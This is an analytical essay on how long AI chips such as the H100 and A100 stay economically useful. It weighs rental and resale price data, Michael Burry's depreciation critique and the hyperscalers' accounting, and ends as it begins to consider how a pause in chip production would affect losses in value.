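*Depreciation* (2025), a blog post that compares AI chips with Bitcoin-mining machines, counts a machine as obsolete when its output no longer pays for its electricity. An estimate that included power costs gave mining machines a life of five quarters, while one based on when they stopped producing any bitcoin gave them about 16.

The test works for an owner with spare power and space. An owner without them should keep a chip as long as its rent exceeds its running cost plus the profit a newer chip would earn from the same power and space. That profit is the newer chip's rent minus its running cost and the yearly cost of owning it. The yearly cost of owning it is its price multiplied by the sum of the discount rate and its expected rate of depreciation. If the old chip has a resale value, the interest and further depreciation on that amount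 also count as a cost of keeping it.

On 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, for $6.75, according to Ornn, a company that publishes indexes of computing prices (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Suppose the H100 draws 700 watts and costs $0.50 an hour to run, and the B200 draws 1,000 watts and costs $0.70. Cao and colleagues put the price of a B200, with its share of the server, at $75,000. If it loses a quarter of its value in the first year and the discount rate is 10%, owning it costs $26,250 that year, or $3.00 an hour.

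The B200 then clears $3.05 an hour, or $2.14 for the power one H100 uses. An owner with no spare power should keep the H100 only if it rents for more than $2.64 an hour. With spare power, the threshold is the H100's running cost of $0.50, ignoring resale value. A power shortage can therefore end a chip's economic life years early, while it still earns several times its running cost.

A chip shortage has the opposite effect. An owner who can't get a B200 has nothing better to put in the H100's place, so the threshold drops back to $0.50. Customers who can't get a B200 will also pay more for the H100.

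The threshold changes quickly with the rents of newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's rent at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. At that rent, an H100 would have to earn about $4.58 an hour to be worth keeping, provided the owner could replace it with a B200 for $75,000. Higher electricity prices also shorten the lives of old chips, because they use more electricity per calculation.

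### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

Accounts of the fall in H100 rents often start from a 2023 on-demand price of more than $8 an hour. That price required no commitment, and customers who signed for a year paid much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks both markets, and the table gives figures from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index averages prices from many providers, with extra weight on the hyperscalers. The contract column shows the middle half of prices in a market survey.

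| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
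| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

In March 2025, SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market in which around a hundred GPU clouds were competing for mostly the same customers. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100.

Contract rents rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to demand from AI agents, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and video generation. Supply was also short. Memory prices jumped, so manufacturers charged much more for servers, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

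The composite index showed almost none of the recovery. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a shortage reduces availability before it raises prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Contract rents are the better guide because most of the business is on contracts of six months or more.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange some rentals, so independent confirmation is useful. Ornn's figure for H100 rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, which 정 attributes to a shortage of newer chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also finds that GPU rents rose during 2026, using data from a third firm, Silicon Data. The price of AI output fell over the same period, which reduces the margins of companies that rent chips to sell AI services and may limit how much more rent they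 can pay.

The level of H100 rents is harder to establish than their direction. In mid-October, an index of transactions with neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The hyperscalers' list prices are higher still. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) gives September prices for a server with eight H100s that work out at $6.88 per chip at Amazon and $11.06 at Google. Comparing Google's list price with the $8 of 2023 would wrongly suggest that H100 rents had never fallen.

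H100 rents rose again in the week to 28 November, but the shortage showed signs of easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described startups quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. If that spreads, the 2026 recovery could be short.

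### The A100, six years after launch

Rents for the A100, an older chip, also rose in 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that its A100 spot index rose 20% between March and September. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them.

Ornn's paper gives costs per unit of AI output, which can be used to estimate an A100's rent. On Llama-2-70B, a mid-sized language model, output from an A100 cost about 8% more than output from an H100. Figures from Cao and colleagues imply that an A100 produces about 42% as much as an H100 on a smaller model. Together these suggest that an A100 rents for about 46% as much as an H100, or between $1.20 and $1.50 an hour in late summer 2026. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two different models and because Ornn's figure for the A100's cost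 is also an estimate.

Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour at most. To estimate running costs, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) multiplies the chip's power draw by the price of electricity and by an overhead factor for cooling and other uses, then adds 3% of the purchase price a year for maintenance. If the chip and its share of the server draw 0.8 kilowatts, the overhead factor is 1.4 and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, power costs $0.09 an hour. Maintenance on a $12,000 chip adds $0.04. The remaining $0.27 is a fairly generous allowance for space, networking and staff.

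An A100 therefore seems to earn at least three times its running cost, so its rent would have to fall by about two thirds before an owner with spare power should switch it off. An owner without spare power might already do better to replace it.

### Second-hand prices

Resale prices have fallen much further than rents. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100 fell 99.4%, from $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell 84.2%, from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900. Elsewhere they price a used A100, possibly the 80-gigabyte version, at $5,800 and a used H100 at $18,500.

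They then fitted a curve to the V100 and A100 prices:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since launch. After τ months, the price has fallen to 37% of P₀. If the exponent β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage of its remaining value every month, and if β is above 1, that percentage grows as the chip ages. Cao and colleagues found a β of 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, and concluded that depreciation accelerates with age.

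The A100's exponent implies that its depreciation accelerates sharply. On the fitted curve, an A100 loses about 1% of its value in its first two years and 43% in its fifth year alone. But the price data begin three or four years after launch, when data centers start to retire chips in bulk, so the flat early part of the curve is a guess.

The curves also do badly outside the points they were fitted to. The V100 curve gives a price of about $715 for May 2024, when the team was buying V100s for $215. That purchase implies an average loss of 47% a year from launch to May 2024, and about 50% a year from then to March 2026. These rates are similar, so the V100's depreciation may hardly have accelerated. The A100 curve implies a price of about $280 in March 2027. An A100 renting for $1.20 an hour would earn that much within ten days, so a fall that steep is unlikely unless A100 rents collapse.

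### Why the measures give different rates

The table converts the prices into average yearly changes, and each side in the dispute over useful lives can find support in it. The H100's resale figure starts from the 2024 list price of about $32,000. The last two rows use Ornn's estimates, published in August 2026, of rents about four years later. These are analysts' estimates, not offers to trade.

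| Measure | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent, composite index | Late 2023 to October 2025 | −34% |
| H100 rent, one-year contracts | Early 2023 to October 2025 | −21% |
| H100 rent, one-year contracts | Early 2023 to April 2026 | −8% |
| H100 resale price | Launch to March 2026 | −14% |
| A100 resale price | Launch to March 2026 | −27% |
| V100 resale price | Launch to March 2026 | −48% |
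| H100 rent, Ornn's estimate | 2026 to about 2030 | −17% |
| A100 rent, Ornn's estimate | 2026 to about 2030 | −7% |

Some of the differences come only from the choice of dates. Moving the end of the period by six months reduces the measured fall in H100 contract rents from 21% a year to 8%.

A chip's resale price can also fall while its rent holds steady, because the price covers all of the chip's remaining years. Suppose a chip has four years left and will earn $5,000 a year after running costs. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth $15,800 now and $12,400 a year later, a fall of more than a fifth. Running costs magnify the effect of a fall in rent on what the owner earns. If an A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run and its rent drops by a third, from $1.20 to $0.80 an hour, its net rent drops by half, from $0.80 to $0.40.

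A second-hand price is also usually for a loose card, which earns nothing until someone installs it in a server with power, cooling and a network. In March 2026, an H100 rented out on a one-year contract brought in about $20,600 a year before running costs, more than the $18,500 price of a used card. An installed H100 was therefore probably worth much more to its owner than its resale price.

Comparing performance per dollar gives another estimate. At Ornn's September rents, output on Llama-2-70B cost $0.26 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) on an H100 and $0.16 on a B200, with both chips fully used. The H100's rent would have had to fall by 38% to match the B200's cost per token. Customers paid the higher price anyway, probably in part because they couldn't get enough B200s. Estimates based on performance assume that everyone can buy the newer chip, which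 was not true in 2026.

They also depend on the task. Ornn found that on gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, the A100 was cheaper than the H100 and slightly cheaper than the B200. Cao and colleagues' figures imply that a V100 produces about 6% of an H100's output on a small model but only 0.5% on a model with 70 billion parameters. The V100's resale price was 0.3% of an H100's.

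### A thin resale market

Few AI chips are resold while they are still new enough to be valuable. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that an owner who sells an installed rack gives up the income from a powered and cooled space, which is scarcer than the chips. When a customer leaves, the owner usually rents the same rack to somebody else. The neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also have loan agreements that forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

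The market for used chips is becoming more organized. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). But much of the public information still consists of asking prices, including those in a report on used chips by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Nobody knows how many chips would sell at those prices, and an owner selling thousands at once would probably get less per chip.

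Estimates for younger chips are mostly guesswork. *Depreciation* uses the hypothetical case of a bank that has to sell a borrower's chips after one year. Its guess, made in October 2025 when rents were at their lowest, is that buyers would pay 20% of the original price, compared with a book value of 80% on a five-year schedule. That now looks much too pessimistic, since used H100s were selling for more than half of their list price three and a half years after launch. But no public record of sales shows what a one-year-old chip is worth, and a large share of the chips now in service are about that age.

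## Are five and six years too long?

Five or six years is probably not too long for chips bought up to about 2023, most of which can still earn several times their running costs. For the far larger number bought since, it is a forecast that nobody can check yet. Critics have a better case against charging the same amount every year, which probably records too little depreciation early in a chip's life, though by less than some of them claim.

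### Burry's $176 billion

The dispute became widely known on 10 November 2025, when Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. In a post on X quoted by the Albany Advertiser, he described extending the lives of assets to boost earnings as "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He wrote that Nvidia's products had a cycle of two to three years, so the companies buying them should not be lengthening the lives of their servers. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

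In *The Useful Life Question*, Parker names the companies as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Burry estimates that Oracle's reported earnings for 2028 will be 26.9% too high and Meta's 20.8% too high. Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, doesn't endorse these numbers and warns against using them without a model that ties each year's purchases to a depreciation schedule.

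If a $40,000 server lasts only three years, a six-year schedule understates its depreciation by $6,667 a year, a sixth of its cost, in each of those years. Over the next three years, the schedule overstates depreciation by the same amount.

Suppose the companies together buy $176 billion of such servers at the start of 2026, 2027 and 2028. By the end of 2028 they have understated depreciation by half the cost of the first batch, a third of the cost of the second and a sixth of the cost of the third, which adds up to $176 billion. Burry may have used different inputs, but these are plausible for November 2025. The four largest buyers' capital spending was roughly $380 billion that year, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), and $176 billion is a little under half of that.

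The table shows how the result changes with the servers' true life and the companies' spending. The second spending figure, $240 billion a year, is the lower of the two estimates of current spending on AI chips given earlier. The model leaves out servers bought before 2026 and assumes that old servers have no resale value.

| True life of servers | Understatement 2026–2028, buying $176bn a year | Understatement 2026–2028, buying $240bn a year |
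|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $264bn | $360bn |
| 2.5 years | $211bn | $288bn |
| 3 years | $176bn | $240bn |
| 4 years | $88bn | $120bn |
| 5 years | $35bn | $48bn |
| 6 years | $0 | $0 |

The size of the understatement depends most on the assumed life of the servers. It halves if they last four years instead of three, and falls by 80% if they last five. It also depends on how fast spending grows. If the companies bought the same value of servers every year for long enough, a three-year and a six-year schedule would produce the same total charge each year, and the understatement would disappear. Spending has grown so much since November 2025 that, if Burry is right about a three-year life, the $176 billion estimate is now too low.

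Burry published a larger estimate in February 2026. According to Mishra (2026), in *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting*, Burry expected the companies to overstate their assets by $226 billion in total through 2028 and their earnings by 24% on average. He now preferred a life of 2.5 years, which could account for much of the increase. If reported earnings are 24% too high, true earnings are about 19% lower than reported. Even for Oracle, where Burry's highest estimate is an overstatement of 62%, they would be 38% lower. Mishra's claim that the companies' profits would vanish on a 2.5-year schedule therefore doesn't follow from these numbers.

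There is little support for calling the longer useful lives fraud. Under US accounting rules, lengthening an asset's useful life is only a change of estimate, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes. The companies also disclosed the changes and, in most cases, the effect on profit. Most made the changes before they had bought many AI chips, so they are very unlikely to have done it to hide the cost of those chips. But they now apply the same useful lives to GPUs, which are very different from ordinary servers, and SiliconANGLE calls it an open question whether such expensive, power-hungry chips will stay in service as long.

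### Do faster releases make chips obsolete sooner?

Burry expects short lives mainly because Nvidia releases new chips so quickly. As MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground* summarizes his argument, Nvidia now brings out a new generation every year instead of every 18 to 24 months, and each one does much more work for the same electricity. He therefore considers the long service of older servers a poor guide to the future. Burry also cites a podcast interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he didn't want to get stuck with a huge amount of one generation, because later ones would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that six-year lives are fiction. MBI Deep Dives takes it as ordinary caution about buying too much at once, which seems the more natural reading, since Nadella was talking about when to buy chips, not when to retire them.

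When a better chip comes out, owners can move their old ones to easier work instead of retiring them. A new chip might train frontier models for a year or two, then run models that answer users' questions, and end up on background jobs. MBI Deep Dives gives the example of YouTube, which could use old A100s overnight to compute a numerical summary of every new video for search and recommendations. It wouldn't matter if the job finished 40 minutes later than it would on newer chips.

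Mihir Kshirsagar, in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), doubts that this "value cascade" can absorb so many chips. Each group of buyers must take the previous group's chips before the next generation arrives, and Nvidia was already selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year when he wrote. His worry is more serious now because Nvidia sold nearly that much in a single quarter this autumn. When those chips are a few years old, around 2029, their owners will need to find less demanding work for far more of them than there are A100s today.

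Kshirsagar's evidence from rents has held up less well. He described the December 2025 rents, $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, as little more than the cost of running the chips. But that cost is only about $0.40 to $0.50 an hour, so owners were collecting more than three times their running costs even near the bottom of the market. Rents for both chips rose in 2026.

Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. In the previous section's example, at late-November rents, an owner with no spare power who could replace an H100 with a B200 should keep the H100 only if it earned at least about $4.58 an hour. That is well above the $3.28 it rented for in September. Such an owner should perhaps already be retiring H100s bought in 2023, after about three years, as Burry would predict. Most owners probably can't, because there aren't enough B200s to buy.

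Amazon's cut in the useful life of some of its equipment, from six years to five, is the best support for Burry in any company's accounts. Meta lengthened its server lives in the same quarter, and Parker considers this the most important evidence in the debate because the two companies made opposite decisions about similar equipment with the same public information. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, replies that useful life means the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can both be right. Either way, Amazon's decision doesn't support a useful life as short as three years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, again gave a figure of five to six years in his latest letter to shareholders.

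### Brightman's argument about returns

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimates a chip's useful life at about three years, based on when it stops making a profit. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that Brightman found an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but was losing over $4,400 by its fourth, a return of minus 34%.

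Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and its yearly depreciation. A chip can fail this test and still be worth running, because its owner has already spent the purchase price and should ignore depreciation when deciding whether to leave it switched on.

His percentages imply that he divided the profit by about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth. Those figures are close to the year-end book values of a $40,000 chip depreciated over six years. If he used book values, the fourth-year loss includes about $6,600 of depreciation. The chip would still have brought in about $2,200 more than its other costs, so an owner with spare power should have kept it running.

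Brightman also says that only about a third of the hyperscalers' spending adds capacity, while the rest replaces obsolete equipment. This is hard to reconcile with how fast the spending has grown. If chips last three years, those bought in 2023 need replacing in 2026. Tully gives AI capital spending of $250 billion for 2024 and a forecast of $650 billion for 2026. Spending was lower in 2023 than in 2024, so replacing everything bought in 2023 would take well under half of the 2026 total. The claim makes more sense if "maintenance" includes whatever a company must spend to keep up with its rivals. Brightman does describe the spending as an arms race in which Amazon, for instance, needs AI services to keep its cloud customers.

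Estimated returns also depend heavily on when they are calculated. In October 2025, *Depreciation* calculated that a B200 rented at $2.80 an hour would take two years to earn back its purchase price of about $50,000, not counting running costs. At the September 2026 rental price of $6.75 an hour, it would take ten months.

### What would shorter lives do to share prices?

The largest estimates in the debate come from The Economist, quoted in *Depreciation*. In September 2025 it estimated that the five companies' combined market value would fall by $780 billion if they depreciated their servers over three years, and by $1.6 trillion if they did so over two. If Jensen Huang's joke about Hopper chips were taken literally, the fall would be $4 trillion, about a third of the companies' value.

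To get these figures, The Economist reduced the companies' pre-tax profit by the extra depreciation and assumed that investors would keep paying the same multiple of profit. That treats a difference in timing, which doesn't affect cash, as a permanent loss of profit. If investors learned only that the companies had changed their depreciation schedules, they would have little reason to take $780 billion off the companies' value.

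They would have good reason to if they learned that the chips stop earning after three years. The companies would then lose three years of rent on every chip and need cash for replacements sooner, and The Economist's method doesn't estimate either effect. *Depreciation* also quotes a more modest estimate from the bank Barclays that higher depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5–10%.

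### The evidence from older chips

People who defend the schedules point to older chips. Zeoli lists when cloud companies retired several earlier Nvidia models. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after eight years. Both clouds kept the K80 for about seven years. Nvidia ended software support for the V100's generation after eight years.

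These ages overstate how long a typical chip was in use, because the clouds bought many of them well after launch. A V100 installed in 2020 and retired in 2025 was in use for only five years. Even so, if chips were worth nothing after two or three years, it would be hard to explain why these services stayed open for seven to nine.

Nvidia made a similar argument about the A100 in a memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* reports that the company described these 2020 chips as still heavily used, and said this justified schedules of four to six years. Burry answered that he had never disputed it. His concern was that newer chips could become functionally obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*. His reply is fair, because new chips came out more slowly during the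 A100's first few years. But 2026, the first of those years he named, is nearly over, and so far rents for older chips have risen.

Nvidia expects the shortage to last at least through 2027, the second of the three years. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would remain tight at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, thinks this weakens Burry's case but doesn't settle the accounting question, since Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older ones.

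In response to the point about the shortage, Burry recalls that parts were scarce throughout 2000, as the dot-com boom was collapsing, and quotes executives at the network equipment maker Cisco who still saw no slowdown that November. Sellers' statements that demand exceeds supply are good evidence about current demand but poor evidence about demand two years from now. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the answer, as does Burry, who has bet against its shares.

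CoreWeave bases its defence on its contracts. Duprey reports in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* that the company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said most customers sign for five years and that older chips keep 95% of their original value. The 95% figure can't refer to resale prices, since used A100s sell for less than half their original price, but it might be true of the rents on some renewed contracts.

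The contracts are better evidence, though mainly about CoreWeave. A customer who has signed for five years must keep paying even if the chips become obsolete after three. The customer therefore bears the loss from obsolescence, and CoreWeave can reasonably expect five years of income from the chips, provided the customer stays solvent. According to Zeoli, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs until 2029. This contract is more informative because the customer knew how good the newer chips were and still agreed to rent a model that will be nine years old when the contract ends.

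Lenders' behavior is ambiguous evidence on whether six years is too long. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders accept straight-line depreciation to zero over six years in their loan agreements. But Zeoli notes that borrowers must repay loans of this kind over three to five years, while the first customer is still paying. The lenders therefore don't need the chips to earn anything in year six.

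Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) add that a larger number of old chips can often do the job of a few new ones when the task is running models instead of training them. They also expect strong demand from China, where AI chips are scarce. In his latest reply, at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Nadella said that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. That is true, but it helps keep up an old chip's rent only if the software doesn't speed up new chips even more.

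### Is the accounting framework to blame?

Cooper, who writes for The Footnotes Analyst, thinks critics are focusing on the wrong issue. He finds the companies' estimates reasonable, partly because they depend on each company's own plans and partly because mistakes later show up in the accounts. If an estimate proves too long, the company must either raise its later depreciation charges or take a loss when it retires the equipment, as Amazon did with its $920 million charge.

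He also points out that a shorter life doesn't always mean a much higher annual charge, because companies depreciate only the part of the cost that they don't expect to get back. If an owner plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, it should charge $8,000 a year. With no resale value, the charge would be $13,333 a year over three years or $6,667 over six. This weakens calculations like Burry's if they assume that a three-year-old chip is worthless. Resale value matters less for the hyperscalers, which seldom sell their chips.

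Cooper objects to two rules. One spreads any correction over future years, so past profits stay as reported. The other concerns assets made of several parts. Unlike US rules, international rules require a company to depreciate each significant part over its own life, for example an aircraft's engines separately from its frame.

Suppose a server costs $400,000, of which $300,000 is for chips that last four years and $100,000 is for other parts that last eight. If the company depreciates them separately, it charges $87,500 a year for the first four years and $12,500 a year for the next four. If it treats the server as one asset, it might use the cost-weighted average life of five years and charge $80,000 a year. That is about 9% too little in each of the first four years, even though every estimate is reasonable. The understatement is much smaller than the one Burry alleges.

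### Equal or front-loaded charges

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to depreciating a chip by the same amount every year, because it earns most of its money early. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It runs for 70% of the hours in a year and costs $0.40 an hour to operate. Zeoli uses actual spot rents for the first three years and a current contract rent of $2.35 an hour for the rest.

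His alternative to straight-line depreciation is a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits. For a six-year life, the digits from one to six add up to 21. The company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. The table compares the two methods.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
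|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

The six-year total is about $101,000, and half of it comes in the first two years. Under straight-line depreciation, the chip's reported profit falls by four fifths between the first year and the sixth. Since most of the hyperscalers' chips are less than two years old, straight-line depreciation makes their current reported profits higher than the average over the chips' lifetimes.

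Sum-of-years-digits depreciation doesn't fit much better overall, despite Zeoli's claim that it follows the cash closely. It fits the first year much better, but from the fourth year to the sixth, reported profit rises by more than half while the chip's cash income stays flat.

The example also depends on the exceptionally high spot rents of 2023. Most customers sign contracts, which were much cheaper that year. With SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rents throughout and Zeoli's other assumptions unchanged, the first two years bring in about 38% of the six-year total instead of half. If income were the same every year, they would bring in 33%.

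Future chips may earn their money earlier than that. If a chip's rent falls by 17% a year, the rate Ornn expects for the H100 between 2026 and 2030, it earns at least 46% of its total rent in the first two years. So the case for larger depreciation charges in the early years is sound if rents start falling again, but weak if the shortage continues.

US accounting rules already let companies front-load depreciation. National Law Review notes that companies may use any systematic and rational method, and that straight-line depreciation is only the industry's habit. Zeoli compares chip owners with car-rental companies, which set depreciation from used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars dropped.

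MBI Deep Dives, which mostly sides with the hyperscalers, concedes that straight-line depreciation makes their near-term earnings look better. It doubts any finance chief will volunteer for higher depreciation charges while investors are watching AI profits so closely. It adds, more charitably, that any more elaborate schedule would involve a lot of guessing. That is a reasonable defence, given how much chip rents have moved in three years.

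### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal separates three of them in Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

1. Do companies spread the cost of their chips too slowly?
2. Do they spend enough to keep up with their competitors?
3. Do the chips earn more than it costs to finance them?

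Burry's $176 billion estimate concerns the first question, while Brightman's evidence mostly concerns the second and third. A company can depreciate its chips sensibly and still have made a bad investment, or quickly replace chips that could still earn money elsewhere. A fully used A100 is still worth running, but that doesn't show that its owner depreciated it at the right rate or made a good return.

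Rajgopal adds that people measure a chip's value in different ways without saying so. Kshirsagar's argument about better new chips concerns replacement value, the cost today of buying the same computing capability. Used-chip prices measure exit value, what a buyer would pay now. Nvidia's argument about busy A100s concerns value in use, the cash a chip will earn its current owner. Of the three, value in use matters most for the cost of a pause, because a pause stops owners from using their chips. Outsiders can't see a chip's value in use, however.

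Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much investors can see. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to other companies, which makes its numbers easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. But Meta uses many of its chips to rank advertisements, so there is no rental price to show what they earn. It doesn't sell them either. A version of the article in Forbes calls for Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit.

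### What would settle it

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that chips bought up to about 2023 generally last only two or three years. The A100 passed that age long ago, and H100s from 2023 are passing it now and still rent for well above their running costs. But we can't yet confirm that a chip bought in 2026 will last six years. Five seems a safer guess, given that Amazon has shortened its own estimate and that many chips will be competing for less demanding work by 2030.

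A fleet table would help most if it listed, for each chip generation, how many chips the company bought and when, what they cost, how heavily it uses them and how many it has retired. Parker wants companies to disclose a separate useful life for each type of equipment, the date of their latest useful-life study, and whether that study considered resale prices and upcoming chips. With the table and these disclosures, an outsider could replace the invented numbers in a calculation like Burry's with real ones.

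For rented chips, Cape Fear Advisors expects the second contract, signed when the first customer's term ends, to show whether the schedules are too long. Those prices will be most informative if customers can by then get as many new chips as they want. If H100s and early Blackwells still rent for several times their running costs in such a market, the five- and six-year schedules will look about right. If their rents fall to near running cost before 2029, Burry will have been early but largely correct about the chips that matter most, since the companies bought so many of them.

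## Would stopping new chips slow the loss of value?

Stopping chip production during a pause would slow the loss of value, and stopping design work too would prevent most of it. If factories kept making better chips while the old ones were off, the old ones would lose value about as fast as if they were running.

### Why rents fall

A chip's hourly rent is roughly the amount of AI work it does in an hour times the price customers pay per unit of work. Five things can change this rent.

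- Better generations of chip do the same work more cheaply, so customers will pay less for time on an old one.
- More copies of the same chip come onto the market, and their owners compete for customers.
- Better software gets more work out of each chip, but it also lowers the price of the work.
- Demand for AI work rises or falls.
- The chip ages: its parts wear, its warranty runs out and its manufacturer supports it less.

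Better chips could account for most of the fall in rents up to 2025. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to Epoch AI's data on data-center GPUs and finds that the price of a given amount of 16-bit calculation falls by about 30% a year. The fall is about 41% a year if each chip's speed is measured at the lowest precision it supports, because newer chips can calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a lower estimate, in which a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, equivalent to a 23% fall in price.

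H100 rents fell at a similar pace up to October 2025, by 21% a year on one-year contracts and 34% on SemiAnalysis's composite index. Better chips may not have been the only cause. Owners were also installing more H100s, which would lower rents, while demand was growing, which would raise them. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

The price of AI output falls much faster than chip rents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers. If better algorithms lowered chip rents as much as they lower the price of output, they alone would have cut H100 rents by about two thirds a year.

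That didn't happen, because better software also raises the output of old chips. When customers can get as many new chips as they want, the price of AI work settles near the cost of doing it on the newest chip. Leaving out differences in running costs, the owner of an old chip can then charge:

old chip's rent = new chip's rent × (old chip's work per hour ÷ new chip's work per hour)

If better software doubles the output of both the old chip and the new one, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, and so does the old chip's rent. Software lowers the old chip's rent only if it helps the new chip more, for example by using a number format that the old chip doesn't support.

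Research on ordinary computers suggests that ageing by itself does little to reduce their value. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2007) found that most of the loss in a used computer's value came from the falling cost of replacing it. The next largest part came from new software and networks that made old computers less productive, even though they could still do everything they did when new. After accounting for this obsolescence, ageing had a negligible effect. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* estimates the total loss at about half of a PC's remaining value with each additional year of use.

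AI chips probably lose value for similar reasons. New models can outgrow old chips, just as new programs outgrew old PCs. To run a 70-billion-parameter model on V100s, which have little memory, Cao and colleagues split it into as many as 80 stages, with one chip per stage. A pause that stopped developers from training larger models would also slow this kind of obsolescence.

### What each pause would stop

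The table shows which causes would continue while the chips were off.

| Cause | Idle-only pause | Production halt | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better generations | Continue | New designs, but no new chips | Stop |
| More supply | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Better software | Continues, more slowly | Continues, more slowly | Continues, more slowly |
| Changes in demand | Continue | Continue | Continue |
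| Ageing | Wear mostly stops, but warranties run out | Wear mostly stops, but warranties run out | Wear mostly stops, but warranties run out |

The next table shows how the rent of one chip changes, starting from 100 when a two-year pause begins. It assumes that better generations of chips normally reduce the rent by 25% a year and that nothing else changes. For the production halt, it also assumes that factories need two years after the restart to fill the market with chips based on the designs that accumulated during the pause.

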